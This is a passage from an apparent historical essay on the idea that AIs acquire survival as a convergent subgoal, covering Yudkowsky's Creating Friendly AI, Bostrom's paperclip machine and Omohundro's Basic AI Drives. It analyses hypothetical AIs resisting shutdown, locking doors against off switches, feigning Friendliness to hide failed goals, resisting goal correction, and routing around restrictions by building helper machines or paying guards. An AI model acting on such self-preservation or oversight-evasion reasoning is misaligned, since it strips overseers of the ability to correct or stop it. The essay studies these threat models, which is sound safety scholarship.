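Yudkowsky answers the objection that any mind able to think about itself will end up valuing itself. He argues that if self-concern arose this way, an AI's goal system would value the goal system and not the whole AI, whereas people value the whole person, which is the unit that reproduces. This is good reason to think that human self-concern comes from selection, but it doesn't rule out other sources in a machine. Yudkowsky admits that a malfunction is more likely to make an AI value some part of its own mind than to make it value a tadpole in a puddle.

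If he is right that self-concern has to be added, designers can leave it out. He thinks it would be hopeless to keep a selfish mind enslaved, especially one that could rewrite itself.

### The broken toe

An AI with no concern for its own welfare can still have a reason to protect its resources. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI controls a city's traffic and needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to model the traffic well enough to reduce congestion. If someone who hates technology removes one gigabyte, the AI has a reason to object, but it wouldn't naturally take this as a personal attack. It might suppose that the culprit wanted more congestion.

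In another example, an AI is walking across a room when it gets distracted and trips over a banana peel. It then gives more weight to the rules of thumb that were telling it to look at the floor, and less to the ones that distracted it. If it has also broken a toe, it reasons that more stress on the fracture would reduce its "ability to traverse additional rooms", which it needs for whatever goal it is pursuing. So it walks in a way that protects the toe and has it repaired as soon as possible.

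The AI looks after its toe because it has more rooms to cross, which is a small-scale example of self-protection derived from another goal. Dr. Gall instead gave his robots pain nerves to make them protect their hands.

Suppose that walking carefully takes 10 seconds longer per room. Walking normally has a 5 percent chance of making the toe much worse, which would add 300 seconds to every later room. If three more rooms come after this one, walking normally costs an expected

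0.05 × 3 × 300 = 45 seconds

so the AI walks carefully. In the last room, the damage would no longer delay anything, and the AI walks normally. A person would probably limp across the last room too, because the toe would still hurt.

Yudkowsky doesn't describe a last room, but this follows if looking after the toe is only a subgoal. The example therefore answers the question about lapsing, which most of the earlier texts leave open. It concerns only a toe, but he applies the same reasoning to personal survival in his next chapter.

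### Would any mind seek its own pleasure?

Yudkowsky also replies to people who expected AI to be selfish no matter how its makers designed it. Some of them held that any rational mind will pursue pleasure and avoid pain. Such a mind would have the same reason to stay switched on as Turing's child machine, which had keys for pleasure and pain.

A more sophisticated version of this objection doesn't depend on feelings. A machine that pursues a goal needs some way to record success, and on this view recording success becomes its real goal, much as a pupil who starts out interested in history can end up interested only in marks.

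Yudkowsky first denies that a mind needs pleasure and pain to learn from its mistakes. He imagines an AI that wants to make a loud noise. It has noticed that thunder follows lightning, and is 80 percent sure that flashes of light cause noise, so it flashes its monitor. If it is right, each flash should work 95 percent of the time. After one flash with no noise, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2) = 0.17

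or 17 percent. After a second, it falls to about 1 percent. By then another flash costs more than the AI can expect to gain, so it gives up, although its failures caused it no pain.

Against the more sophisticated version, he argues that an AI chooses between possible futures by how well they serve its current goals. If it imagines a future in which its goal system has broken down and registers endless success, it reacts with "Uh oh" rather than "Oh boy!" because its current goals would go unfulfilled. He adds that if a register of success could replace the goal, a belief about the register could presumably replace the register, and so on with no clear end.

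This reply works for the machine he proposes, which predicts what its actions will do and compares the results with a goal about the outside world. It doesn't cover a machine that learns to do whatever brings it a signal, such as Turing's child machine, which might well come to seek the signal itself. Yudkowsky gives good reasons to think that a mind need not seek its own pleasure, but he also lists an AI that values its own indicator of success among the ways a design can fail.

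### Breeding AI by competition

People could also accept that selfishness comes from evolution but argue that competition will produce it in AI too. In the economic version of this argument, selfish people who trade have built much more productive societies than central planners have. A community of selfish AIs might therefore outperform one whose members shared a goal.

Yudkowsky replies that trade works so well for people because they are selfish and trade gives them a way to co-operate. AIs with a shared goal could adopt any arrangement that worked, including competition, as a subgoal, for example by giving more computing power to whichever of them thought most effectively. Selfish AIs would have fewer options, because each would accept only arrangements that served its own interests.

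The biological version is harder to answer. Its claim is that people can build AI only by evolution, which means copying programs with random changes, keeping the best and repeating. Yudkowsky points out that the result depends on what the programs compete at. If they play chess, they will evolve an instinct for preserving pawns but none for preserving their own memory, because their opponents threaten only the pawns. Such programs would be like Butler's steam engines, which people keep because they are useful.

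This is true as long as the computers are reliable. If some programs lost games because another program overwrote their memory, those that guarded their memory would win more often, and selection would favour a kind of self-protection. Yudkowsky accepts that a contest in which programs ate one another, as animals do, would favour programs that put themselves first. He calls undirected evolution unsafe and says he can't think of any way to make it acceptably safe.

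His main solution was not to use evolution. The Institute had no plans to, but he worried that other projects would, since the method was popular with academics and might attract ten times as much funding as its nearest rivals. He was equally opposed to deliberately making an AI selfish. Other instincts limit human selfishness, but an AI whose only final goal was its own welfare would be selfish in the way a bacterium is.

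### Could a habit outlive its reason?

A machine could also acquire something like a survival instinct without anyone designing or breeding it in. Suppose the machine has good reason to protect itself for several years and learns shortcuts for doing so quickly. It might keep using those shortcuts after the reason is gone. In the formula from the locked-door example, the derived motive would have become *d*, the built-in penalty, and the machine would lock the door even when an equally good successor was waiting.

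Yudkowsky calls this habituation. He observes that people who worry about it tend to choose examples such as personal survival, which humans already care about for evolutionary reasons. His own example is a mistake no human would make. For eight weeks, a programmer asks an AI for the time, always between 6:22 and 6:53 in the evening. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI, which has got used to starting with "six", answers "Six-thirteen PM."

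The AI has no reason to defend this habit, because its goal is to give the right time. If it can foresee such errors, it will try to prevent them. He suggests the AI could record which subgoal each shortcut came from and drop the shortcut when the subgoal lapses. It could also check habitual actions against its goals before acting, which takes a fast processor very little time. He expects many harmless errors to appear before a dangerous one, and thinks errors will become rarer as the AI becomes more intelligent.

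A habit of self-protection might not give such a warning. The mistake about the time is obvious at 7:13, but self-protection may be the right choice every time until someone has a good reason to switch the machine off. The first visible error could then be serious. Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky describes a similar nightmare, in which a young AI makes an innocent mistake that wrecks its goals when it is clever enough to hide the problem from its programmers but not yet clever enough to find the mistake.

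His reply also assumes that habits can't change an AI's final goals. In his design, the goals are separate from the habits, and the AI values an action only because it predicts that the action will serve its goals. As an exception, he says in a footnote that a habit could cause a catastrophic failure if it affected the AI's decisions about changing its own goals, so the AI should always make those decisions consciously.

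Yudkowsky contrasts his design with one in which value spreads by association. If such a machine liked loud noises and had seen lightning with thunder, it would become fond of flashes. It would keep flashing its monitor even though no noise followed. It might also become fond of running, since it was running whenever it succeeded. He regards association as simply a worse design. But today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which developers train without writing their goals into a separate part, so their habits might change their goals.

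## Survival as a convergent subgoal in Creating Friendly AI

In the fifth chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, Yudkowsky argued that survival is useful for so many different goals that it will turn up as a subgoal even if nobody designs it in. He therefore expected most AIs to have a reason to survive, but denied that they would value survival for its own sake unless the way they were made gave them that value. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* came seven years later.

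### How a subgoal gets its value

The argument depends on Yudkowsky's account, two chapters earlier, of how a goal-directed mind assigns value. Such a mind has one picture of the world as it is and another of the world as it should be, and it chooses the action it expects to lead from the first to the second. It values a subgoal only for what it expects the subgoal to lead to.

He gives an example with numbers. A mind is deciding whether to do A. Doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it has a desirability of 8.94, so A is better by

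23.75 − 8.94 = 14.81

Suppose that something else, E, has to happen before A can, and that E has an 83 percent chance of leading to A. The mind then values E at

0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29

Later, one of the things A is good for becomes less important. The desirability of A drops to 19, so its advantage over not doing A drops to 10.06. The value of E falls to 8.35, although nothing about E has changed.

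An AI's self-protection is derived when it values still running tomorrow only as a means to its task. For example, in the morning it might assign a value of 12.29 to still running tomorrow, then lower that to 8.35 in the afternoon because the task has become less important. The value would be zero if doing the task were no better than leaving it undone.

Yudkowsky's figure of 12.29 holds only if A cannot happen without E. If someone else would do the task with probability 0.5 while the AI was off, running would raise the probability of A by only 33 percentage points, and the AI would value running at 4.89. The same subtraction applies to the successor in the locked-door example.

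A subgoal also depends on what the mind believes. Yudkowsky writes that a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

He adds that a mind with enough computing power could do without subgoals. It would predict how well each possible action served its final goals and choose the best. Subgoals only save a mind from working everything out from the beginning each time. If he is right, an inspector could search such a mind for a wish to survive and find nothing, even though it avoided being switched off whenever that would have interfered with its plans.

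### An agent with the same goals

The relevant part of the fifth chapter, "Convergent Subgoals", is less than three pages long. Yudkowsky writes that such subgoals "will pop up even if not designed". His most obvious example is becoming more effective, since an AI that can do more is better at almost anything.

He then qualifies this, saying that an AI with a typical goal wants the future to contain an effective agent with that goal, but has no special reason to want that agent to be itself. "Personal continuity doesn't enter into it," he writes. An agent with exactly the same goals that had just arrived from the star Aldebaran would do just as well.

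Survival comes in because it is convenient. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The AI has a goal that will go better if someone keeps working on it.
2. So the AI wants there to be an agent in the future that has this goal and is good at achieving it.
3. The AI already has the goal, so keeping itself in existence is a simple way to make sure that such an agent exists.

The third step is also why the visitor from Aldebaran would seldom be a real alternative. The AI would have to find out what the visitor wanted, and the visitor might be lying. Omohundro later made a similar point about copies.

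Yudkowsky puts survival two levels below the final goal and calls it a "sub-subgoal". This subgoal would lapse if the AI were no longer needed to achieve the final goal.

Yudkowsky describes another convergent subgoal earlier in Creating Friendly AI, where he discusses whether AIs would be friendly only to people who were friendly to them. An AI that lives among people who can hurt it, or who have something it wants, has a reason to stay on good terms with them. He says this holds for Friendly AIs, for selfish ones, for an AI that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake, and even for one whose final goal is to exterminate humanity.

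The cheesecake builder is polite to its neighbours partly to protect itself peacefully, since angry neighbours might damage it or withhold their cream cheese. But the politeness is a subgoal and lasts only as long as it is useful. Yudkowsky says that the motive would disappear once AIs had the physical power to try to wipe people out. People who had lived pleasantly with such an AI for years would have learned very little about what it would do when it no longer needed them.

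The cheesecake example is important to the history of the idea because nobody's safety depends on the cheesecake, whereas people's safety did depend on the guardian machines of earlier fiction.

### Goals that don't need a survivor

Yudkowsky says that a subgoal can be convergent for typical goals without being convergent for all goals. He adds that survival is useful only if the final goal needs "constant tending and supervision", or at least benefits from it.

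*Creating Friendly AI* gives the example of a thermostat that turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heating at 72. If the thermostat stops, the temperature will drift away from 73. An AI with the goal of keeping the house at 73 degrees would therefore have a reason to keep running for as long as the house stood.

Other goals can be achieved in a way that nothing later can undo. Once the AI has achieved such a goal, its continued existence has no value to it. Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that even time travel must be unable to undo the result, if the AI considers time travel possible.

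Few goals would meet this condition in practice, because an AI can doubt whether it has succeeded. Suppose it has proved a theorem and is 99.9 percent sure the proof is correct. If a correct proof is worth 100 points, and checking the proof again would catch and repair any error, staying on for another check is worth up to 0.1 points. This is a very weak reason to resist being switched off, but the AI has no other goal left, so it would resist if doing so lost it fewer points than the check would gain.

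If an AI had nothing left to achieve, Yudkowsky writes, every action would have zero desirability and the AI would have no way to choose between them. He thinks it would most likely stop acting, act at random (which he compares to an epileptic fit), or get stuck pursuing an old subgoal that it had failed to cancel. He doesn't say which subgoal, but if it were survival, the AI would guard its off switch even though surviving no longer served any goal, and observers would probably conclude that it was afraid to die.

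Finally, an AI whose goal is to terminate itself will not adopt survival as a subgoal. Omohundro would later allow the same exception.

### Why Yudkowsky wasn't alarmed

Yudkowsky explains why almost any AI would find survival useful, then writes that convergent subgoals are "not a killer problem for Friendly AI". He argues that a subgoal can't compete with the final goal because it gets all its value from that goal. He says it is an interesting fact about minds in general that many others would have the same subgoal, but that this gives the subgoal no "magical powers" in any particular mind.

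In the book's list of frequently asked questions, he says the question people ask him most often is what happens if an AI's subgoals overthrow its final goals. He compares this to someone building a tower of blocks who needs one more for the top and takes it from the bottom. The builder needed the block only to build the tower, so a competent builder who sees that the tower will fall leaves the bottom block where it is.

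The AI Yudkowsky hopes for has people's welfare as its final goal. If it could survive only by hurting people, surviving would defeat the goal it was meant to serve. In the terms of his example, suppose the AI's survival is worth 12.29 points to people, but preventing a switch-off would do them 20 points of harm. The AI would let them switch it off.

On the same figures, the AI would come out 10.29 points ahead if it prevented the switch-off in another way that did only 2 points of harm. Asimov's Machines did something very similar when they arranged for their opponents to lose their jobs. Yudkowsky's reasoning implies that a Friendly AI won't protect itself when that would do people more harm than good, but not that it will let people switch it off whenever they like. For that he needs a further argument, which he calls "unity of will".

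He also found convergent subgoals useful. Some produce good behaviour, such as curiosity and self-improvement, that programmers needn't add. Others helped him decide which actions programmers should warn a young AI against before it could see the dangers itself. He also used them to predict what an AI would do if its Friendliness failed, even without knowing what goal it ended up with.

*Creating Friendly AI* lists two convergent subgoals to avoid. One is turning all the matter in the solar system, including people, into computers. Yudkowsky says that even if the extra computing power helped the AI only very slightly, that would be reason enough to do it if the AI's goals give no value to the solar system as it is now. The other is preserving its current goals, which would stop the programmers from correcting them. Survival is not one of the two. Perhaps he thought it would be harmless in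 an AI with the right goals, and a minor concern in one that was going to turn the planet into computers.

He predicts a failed AI's behaviour in more detail in a part of the book about recording everything an AI does. He expects that such an AI, if it were as capable as a person, would realise that its programmers were now its opponents. Its best plan would be to pretend to be Friendly and hide the change until it was far more intelligent than they were. This derived self-protection needs no barricade or threat, because the AI avoids correction by giving nobody a reason to correct it.

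The AI might instead offer to make no trouble if the programmers store it on a disk until it can have the rights of a citizen. It would agree to be switched off, perhaps for years, because it expected to have more influence afterwards. Creating Friendly AI says this offer would depend on the AI's chance of winning a fight and on how it values a share of the world compared with the whole. There were about six billion people at the time, so an equal share of the solar system would be one six-billionth. An AI that valued the whole exactly six billion times as much as that share would value a certain share and a one-in-six-billion chance of taking everything equally. Most people would much prefer the certain share.

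The LessWrong Wiki warns that we may be able to predict which convergent subgoals an AI will pursue but not how it will pursue them, since it may think of methods that would not occur to us.

### The Riemann Hypothesis catastrophe

Yudkowsky's main example of a subgoal that destroys what people care about involves the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Someone asks an AI to settle it. The AI decides that it needs more computing power, turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, and exterminates humanity in the process.

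Yudkowsky sees two ways this could happen. In one, the AI is Friendly and works on the problem only because somebody asked it to, but it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice that its plan will kill everyone, including the person who asked. He thinks simple precautions would help. For instance, the AI could check how many grams of matter a plan would affect, and think much harder about the consequences if the number was large. He also thinks that an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to see that people would object, and that programmers would see many smaller mistakes of this kind in the laboratory first.

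In the other, the AI's programmers have made solving the problem its final goal, and possibly its only one. The AI makes no mistake at all. Suppose a proof is worth 100 points to it, that it would find one with probability 0.99 using the computers it has, and with probability 0.999 using the whole solar system. Converting the solar system gains it

100 × (0.999 − 0.99) = 0.9

points, and people's deaths cost it nothing, so it goes ahead.

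The example doesn't mention an off switch, but we can add one. If nobody else could find the proof, being switched off would lose this AI 99 points. That is 110 times the 0.9 points it gains by taking apart the solar system, so it would certainly lock a door to keep people from the switch. Once it had the proof and was sure it was correct, it would have no more reason to survive, because nothing can undo a proof, but by then nobody would be left to switch it off.

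So convergent subgoals are harmless only in an AI whose final goal is right, as Yudkowsky says. He gives the tendency to convert everything into computers as the main reason to ensure that the first superintelligent AI is Friendly. When he says that convergent subgoals aren't a killer problem for Friendly AI, he means an AI whose programmers have already solved the main problem.

This is less reassuring if programmers are likely to get the goal wrong. Yudkowsky writes that making the Riemann Hypothesis an AI's final goal would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he thinks people are strongly drawn to a milder form of the same error. They want something for a reason, such as a proof to read and enjoy, but give the AI only the goal, because an unconditional order sounds safer. He says such proposals are common among people who worry about controlling AI.

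In a footnote to his traffic example, Yudkowsky describes an AI that regards congestion as bad in itself, instead of reducing it because people want to get to places on time. It might start running over pedestrians to speed up the traffic. He says it would be an ordinary traffic controller that had never considered that running over pedestrians was bad, not a fanatic. He calls this extremely dangerous even in an AI that could never become more than a traffic controller. The example shows that he didn't think the danger was limited to superintelligent machines or exceptionally stupid designers.

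Nor would smaller mistakes necessarily give a warning, since an AI with the wrong final goal has a reason to hide it.

### Agreeing about safeguards

Yudkowsky doubted that restraints would hold an AI that didn't want them, because an AI that can rewrite its own program can remove them. He wrote several times that if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, "you've already lost". He therefore needed a reason for a Friendly AI to want people to be able to stop it.

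Yudkowsky uses the term "unity of will" for the agreement that programmers and an AI can reach if neither gives any special weight to itself. People find this difficult, he says, because we automatically put ourselves in the speaker's place. If John Doe tells Sally Smith that his philosophy is to look out for John Doe, she hears advice to look out for Sally Smith. But two people discussing whether a third is trustworthy can expect to reach much the same answer. His example has Susan Calvin, Asimov's robot psychologist, and Sarah Connor, the heroine of the *Terminator* films, assess a stranger together.

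Yudkowsky expects a Friendly AI to think about itself as it would about a stranger. If people asked one of two similar AIs whether to trust the other, it would say that the other was new and untested, and that some safeguards would be a good idea. If it then examined its own program, it should say the same about itself, because it has no selfish motive to make an exception.

The safeguards may even get in its way. Suppose a safeguard costs a Friendly AI 1 point in lost efficiency, but would prevent 50 points of harm if the AI's Friendliness failed. If the AI thinks that its chance of failing is 5 percent, the safeguard costs

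0.95 × 1 = 0.95

points on average and saves

0.05 × 50 = 2.5

so the AI wants the safeguard. It is protecting its goal against a future version of itself. This turns the argument for survival round, since an AI that wants an effective agent with its goals to exist also has a reason to prevent an effective agent with different goals from existing, even if that agent would be itself.

With these figures, the AI stops wanting the safeguard once it thinks its chance of failing is below about 2 percent. If the programmers still put the chance at 5 percent, they and the AI will disagree about the switch even though they want exactly the same thing. Yudkowsky gives two reasons why such disagreements should be rare or minor. The AI would lose a lot by falling out with the programmers, so it would give way over small differences. The chance of failure is also a matter of fact, so both sides can expect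 to agree once they know more, and can put off the argument until then.

He also wanted a young AI to distrust some of its own conclusions. His example is a rule that it should never try to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. We can illustrate his reasoning with 1,000 possible future versions of the AI, of which 50 have failed and 950 are still Friendly. Of the failed versions, 40 want to hide something. So do 10 of the Friendly ones, because they have run into a case where hiding something would be for the best, perhaps because a programmer is about to make a terrible mistake. If all we know about a version is that it wants to hide something, the chance that it has failed is 40 in 50, or 80 percent. The AI should therefore help its programmers build a safeguard that stops all 50 versions that want to hide something, although 10 of them would be right to do so.

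By the same reasoning, an AI that finds itself planning to stop people from turning it off could treat the plan as a sign that something has gone wrong with it. Yudkowsky doesn't apply the reasoning to an off switch himself, but he says that the AI should understand the rule broadly enough not to interfere with the programmers' means of changing it.

*Creating Friendly AI* also addresses the AI's motive to preserve its goals. It describes an AI with three final goals whose programmers want to delete one. If the AI is certain of its goals, it refuses, because it predicts that the change would lead to a future that serves only two of them. The paper therefore proposes that the AI treat its goals as its best guess about what Friendliness is, and treat what the programmers tell it as evidence. The AI would then see deleting the third goal as correcting an error. This also weakens its reason to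 survive, since an AI that doubts its own goals has less reason to think the world needs an agent with exactly those goals.

Yudkowsky expected a young AI to follow human decisions even when they looked catastrophic to it, though it would first complain as much as possible. It would defer because its programmers would know more about Friendliness than it did, and it could correct their smaller mistakes later.

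### Fifty thousand improvements

*Creating Friendly AI* discusses shutting down an AI most directly in its advice on what to do if one suddenly starts improving itself very quickly. Yudkowsky worried that such an AI might become far more intelligent than people within hours, before its programmers had finished teaching it to be Friendly. None of the paper's frequently asked questions is about switching an AI off.

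His solution is to count the improvements an AI has made to itself since a programmer last checked it. For example, an AI that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day should stop improving itself and call the programmers when the count reaches 50,000. If the count still reaches 51,000, it should save its state and shut down. He thought that shutting down at 50,000 would be too extreme and would come close to treating the AI as an enemy.

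In a primitive AI, pausing self-improvement is a simple piece of programming. But Yudkowsky writes that a more mature AI could notice the pause, and he imagines it thinking, "Hey, something shut me down for eight hours!" It would then discover that its self-improvement had been off and ask whether that was a bad thing. It would have good reason to think so, since it improves itself in order to serve people better and can't do that while switched off. Yudkowsky says that such an AI may not go along with the pause unless it sees a justification for it.

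*Creating Friendly AI* applies the shutdown argument to an AI whose goals are exactly what its makers intended. Yudkowsky expects that the AI may resist shutdown even though it has no survival instinct and nothing has gone wrong with its Friendliness.

Yudkowsky proposes that the programmers teach the AI that too much self-improvement without guidance may make it unFriendly. Further improvement, previously worth 1,000 points to the AI, would then be worth −100 after 50,000 unchecked improvements and −10,000 after 51,000. The AI would stop because stopping served its goal. In case this fails, he adds an automatic shutdown at 51,050 improvements for an AI that is neither very primitive nor fully aware of its own program. He thinks the programmers may keep the shutdown secret, but only if the AI, on finding it later, would agree that its earlier self had been unreliable enough to need one.

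All of this concerns a temporary stop. Yudkowsky writes that a permanent delay would probably be impossible to justify to any AI that reasons properly about its goals, Friendly or not. He also expects almost all the special rules for a young AI to lapse when it becomes superintelligent, because they exist only to guard against its mistakes. He says in the FAQ that a fully developed Friendly AI would be independent of its programmers and would refuse them any request it would refuse from anyone else.

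In Yudkowsky's plan, people can switch the AI off while it is young, because it agrees that they know better. Later they could do so only if it judged that being off was best for everyone. This is no loss if the AI really is Friendly and wiser than we are, but nobody could stop it if it had convinced itself and its programmers that it was ready when it was not. Yudkowsky accepts that a young AI might overestimate its own intelligence. He thinks it would be just as likely to underestimate it, since it has no human vanity, and that waiting a little longer than seemed necessary would make up for any overestimate.

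### Before June 2001

Yudkowsky announced his April draft on the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed future technology. He had begun it as part of a paper called "Coding a Transhuman AI". His summary of the draft mentions "subgoal stomps", his term for subgoals that damage the goals they are supposed to serve. In the published book, the passage on convergent subgoals comes directly after the discussion of subgoal stomps. The announcement doesn't mention convergence or survival, so it is only weak evidence that the argument was already in the draft.

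Yudkowsky may have had the idea well before he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, or learned it from somebody else. According to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the Extropians list began in 1991 and hosted hundreds of discussions in which people proposed important ideas that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others later developed in public. Muehlhauser says the members had agreed to keep the pre-1998 discussions private. A reader replied that the surviving archive also includes posts from 1996 and 1997. But the archive still lacks the list's first five years, so it is risky to call Yudkowsky the first person to have the idea.

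*Creating Friendly AI* has received little credit for describing survival as a convergent subgoal. Muehlhauser's timeline stops in 1993, too early for the book to have its own entry, but it lists the book as further reading on the difficulty of specifying human values, not on convergent subgoals. According to the LessWrong Wiki, Yudkowsky echoes Omohundro's point that such subgoals don't rule out Friendly AI, but Yudkowsky published that point first.

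## From Bostrom's paperclip machine to the basic AI drives, 2003 to 2008

Two years after *Creating Friendly AI*, Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. People still use this machine as the standard example of a harmless goal with terrible results. Bostrom says that it would resist "with all its might" any attempt to alter its goal.

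Bostrom uses the paperclip machine to show that artificial minds needn't share human motives. Just before introducing it, he says that people are rarely willing slaves, but he sees nothing implausible in a superintelligence that serves people and has no desire to revolt.

Bostrom also explains why a machine would defend its goal. It evaluates every option by its current goal, and switching to a different goal would usually make the current one less likely to be achieved. He compares this to friendship, saying that someone who is trying to become a person who wants to hurt you isn't your friend.

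This is good news if the goal is good, because a friendly superintelligence will not deliberately stop being friendly. The argument covers only minds with a clearly identified top goal. Bostrom thinks people may not have one, but he recommends building a superintelligence that does. If programmers get that goal wrong, however, the machine has a reason to defend the mistake. Bostrom's paperclip machine results from such a mistake, and it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

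### Changing the goal or stopping the machine

Protecting a goal is different from protecting oneself, although a machine will often do both at once. Suppose the paperclip machine's owners are unhappy with it and have two options. They can switch it off and give its steel back to an old factory, which will make 200,000 paperclips. Or they can reprogram it to make staples, in which case it will use all the steel and nobody will make any paperclips.

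If Bostrom's machine must either be switched off or make staples instead, it should prefer to be switched off, because that results in 200,000 paperclips rather than none. A machine that was afraid of dying would choose to make staples, because it would still be running.

A machine may also accept a new goal in order to survive. Omohundro later wrote that a chess robot would resist if someone tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But he added that a system might accept a new goal if the alternative, such as being shut down, would be worse for its present goal. A robot that expects to play 500 more games of chess with the new goal, and none if it is off, should accept the change.

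Bostrom says that a superintelligence could probably thwart any attempt to keep it from achieving its top goal, and that it could kill other agents, persuade them, or block their interference. Switching off the paperclip machine would be such an attempt, but he doesn't say whether the machine would resist. He describes a superintelligence's power, much as Good did in 1970, to show how much depends on the goal it starts with. A reader has to add that the machine would foresee being switched off and consider the paperclips that would go unmade.

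Bostrom may have known the missing step, which is that most goals make survival useful. *Creating Friendly AI* had already argued this, and he cites that book for the idea that the top goal should be friendliness. He also calls his own paper a cartoonish sketch of a few ideas, so he may have chosen to leave the point out.

By June 2006, Yudkowsky had drafted a chapter on AI and global risk, which appeared in 2008. In *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a message to several mailing lists, he replies to Bill Hibbard, whom the draft criticises. Hibbard had suggested in 2001 that superintelligent machines should have a hard-wired ability to recognise expressions of human happiness, and should value them. Yudkowsky says that many researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he criticised Hibbard because Hibbard had published his. Their dispute is about which goal to give a machine, whereas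 Omohundro began with a goal that hardly anyone would argue about.

### From slow programmers to rational machines

Omohundro came to the subject through his company, Self-Aware Systems, which aimed to build software that could write and improve itself because he thought people were bad at writing software. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, cites an estimate that a program of a million lines takes about 5,600 person-months, or about nine lines per programmer per day. He also recalls about 30 lines of code that fifteen researchers and graduate students examined over six months before anyone found the error.

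Software that writes itself has to make many decisions with incomplete information, such as how much memory to give each part of a program and how long to keep improving the program before running it. Omohundro took his theory of such decisions from economics. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described a rational agent that gives every possible future a score and chooses the action with the highest expected score. Economists call the scoring rule a utility function. The machine that locked its door in the earlier example chose in this way.

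Few AI programs worked like that in 2007. Omohundro thought future ones would, based on a theorem that any agent that doesn't behave as if it were following the economists' rule can lose resources and get nothing in return. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) gives the example of someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person will drive in a circle, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better.

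Inconsistent beliefs can be just as expensive. Suppose a machine thinks each horse in a two-horse race has a 60 percent chance of winning. It considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first horse wins, and the same for a ticket on the second. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for $1.20, pays out one dollar, and keeps 20 cents whichever horse wins.

Natural selection removes weaknesses like these only in situations that animals meet. Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in the bumper of his family's car for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month. Birds that had evolved among shiny cars would ignore such reflections. A machine that examines its own program can look for weaknesses and remove them before it meets a situation that exposes them. Omohundro concludes that self-improving machines will become more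 and more like the economists' rational agent, whatever their initial design.

He gave this talk on 9 September 2007 at the Singularity Institute's conference in San Francisco, and it already contains his whole argument about survival. For most agents, he says, being shut off means their goals fail, so such an agent will work hard to preserve itself, "even if that is not directly built in to it". His example is a programmer who only wanted a chess program and finds that "the damn thing is trying to protect itself from being shut off".

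Omohundro expects almost any final goal to produce four subgoals: self-preservation, using resources efficiently, acquiring more of them, and finding creative new ways to serve the goal. Some of the methods of self-preservation he describes are peaceful. For example, a weak machine could scramble its store of energy so that no other machine could use it without a key. If a stronger machine attacked, the weak one could destroy the key and leave the attacker with nothing useful, so the stronger machine would do better to trade.

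Omohundro overstates his case in this talk when he says that an agent gives the lowest possible score to a future in which it dies. The paperclip machine would give a lower score to a future full of staples, and a machine with a good successor might lose almost nothing by dying. In his conference talk the next year, he said only that being turned off would have "very, very low utility" for a chess robot, which is right if nobody is going to replace the robot.

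### The Basic AI Drives

Omohundro put *The Basic AI Drives* on his website at the end of November 2007 and revised it in January 2008. He presented it in Memphis on 3 March 2008, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle many kinds of task). The paper takes up ten pages among the workshop papers at the back of the proceedings, according to dblp, an index of computer science publications.

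Omohundro (2008) opens by arguing that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety".

His ten-minute talk at the conference gives the steps that lead from chess to the off switch:

1. The robot takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal.
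2. Improving its own program is an especially valuable action, since it will play better chess ever after. It is also dangerous, because a careless change could alter the goal, so the robot studies itself first.
3. The robot foresees that later versions of itself will make changes too. To keep them working for its present goal, it has to state that goal clearly.
4. If it has several goals, such as chess and checkers, it must decide how much each one counts. It does this with a utility function.
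5. It removes any inconsistencies that would waste its resources, and so comes to act like a rational economic agent.
6. It protects the utility function, because a change to it would spoil everything the robot does afterwards.
7. It protects itself, because it will play no chess if someone turns it off or destroys it.

The last step doesn't depend on all the others. A robot that predicts what will happen if someone pulls the plug, and prefers to go on playing, already has a reason to guard the plug, even if its preferences are inconsistent. Steps 2 to 5 are meant to make the claim general by showing that every kind of system would come to reason in the same way.

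The economic theorem can't establish the last step by itself either. It requires a machine's preferences to be consistent, but it doesn't limit what they are about. A machine that wants above all to let people switch it off can have consistent preferences, so a bookmaker couldn't exploit it. To conclude that a machine will protect itself, Omohundro also has to assume that stopping the machine would set back its goal. That assumption is very natural for a machine that plays chess, but less natural for one whose goal is to do as its operators say.

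Omohundro's argument for generality also depends on machines being able to rewrite themselves. If they couldn't, they might stay as muddled as their designers made them. He thought trying to prevent self-modification was hopeless, because an intelligent machine whose goals would benefit from a change will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion against altering its own code, it might build a second machine to do the altered computations, or put a new layer of software on top of the old one and change only the new layer.

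The same method could defeat a simple rule against touching the off switch. A robot that won't touch the switch may still pay a guard to stand in front of it. The machine in Good's 1970 paper did something similar when it chose its own operators.

### What Omohundro meant by a drive

In the summary on his website, Omohundro defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The word "drive" suggests hunger, or the fear that Čapek's Dr. Gall tried to create with pain nerves, but Omohundro's chess robot has no instinct to live. Its self-protection is therefore derived, in the terms used here.

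He had explained in 2007 that a machine could go against a drive that contradicted its main goals, but that doing so would leave it economically worse off. A chess robot that let people turn it off would play fewer games, so it would accept this only if it got something in return that counted for more under its goals.

Omohundro's claim can be tested because his definition exempts a machine only if the drive has been "explicitly" counteracted. Without that word, he could explain away any machine that lets people switch it off by saying that somebody must have counteracted the drive. We would have good evidence against him if a capable machine understood that being switched off would ruin its task, could easily prevent it, and did nothing, although its makers had done nothing to make it accept being switched off.

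### Revenge as a reason to change one's goals

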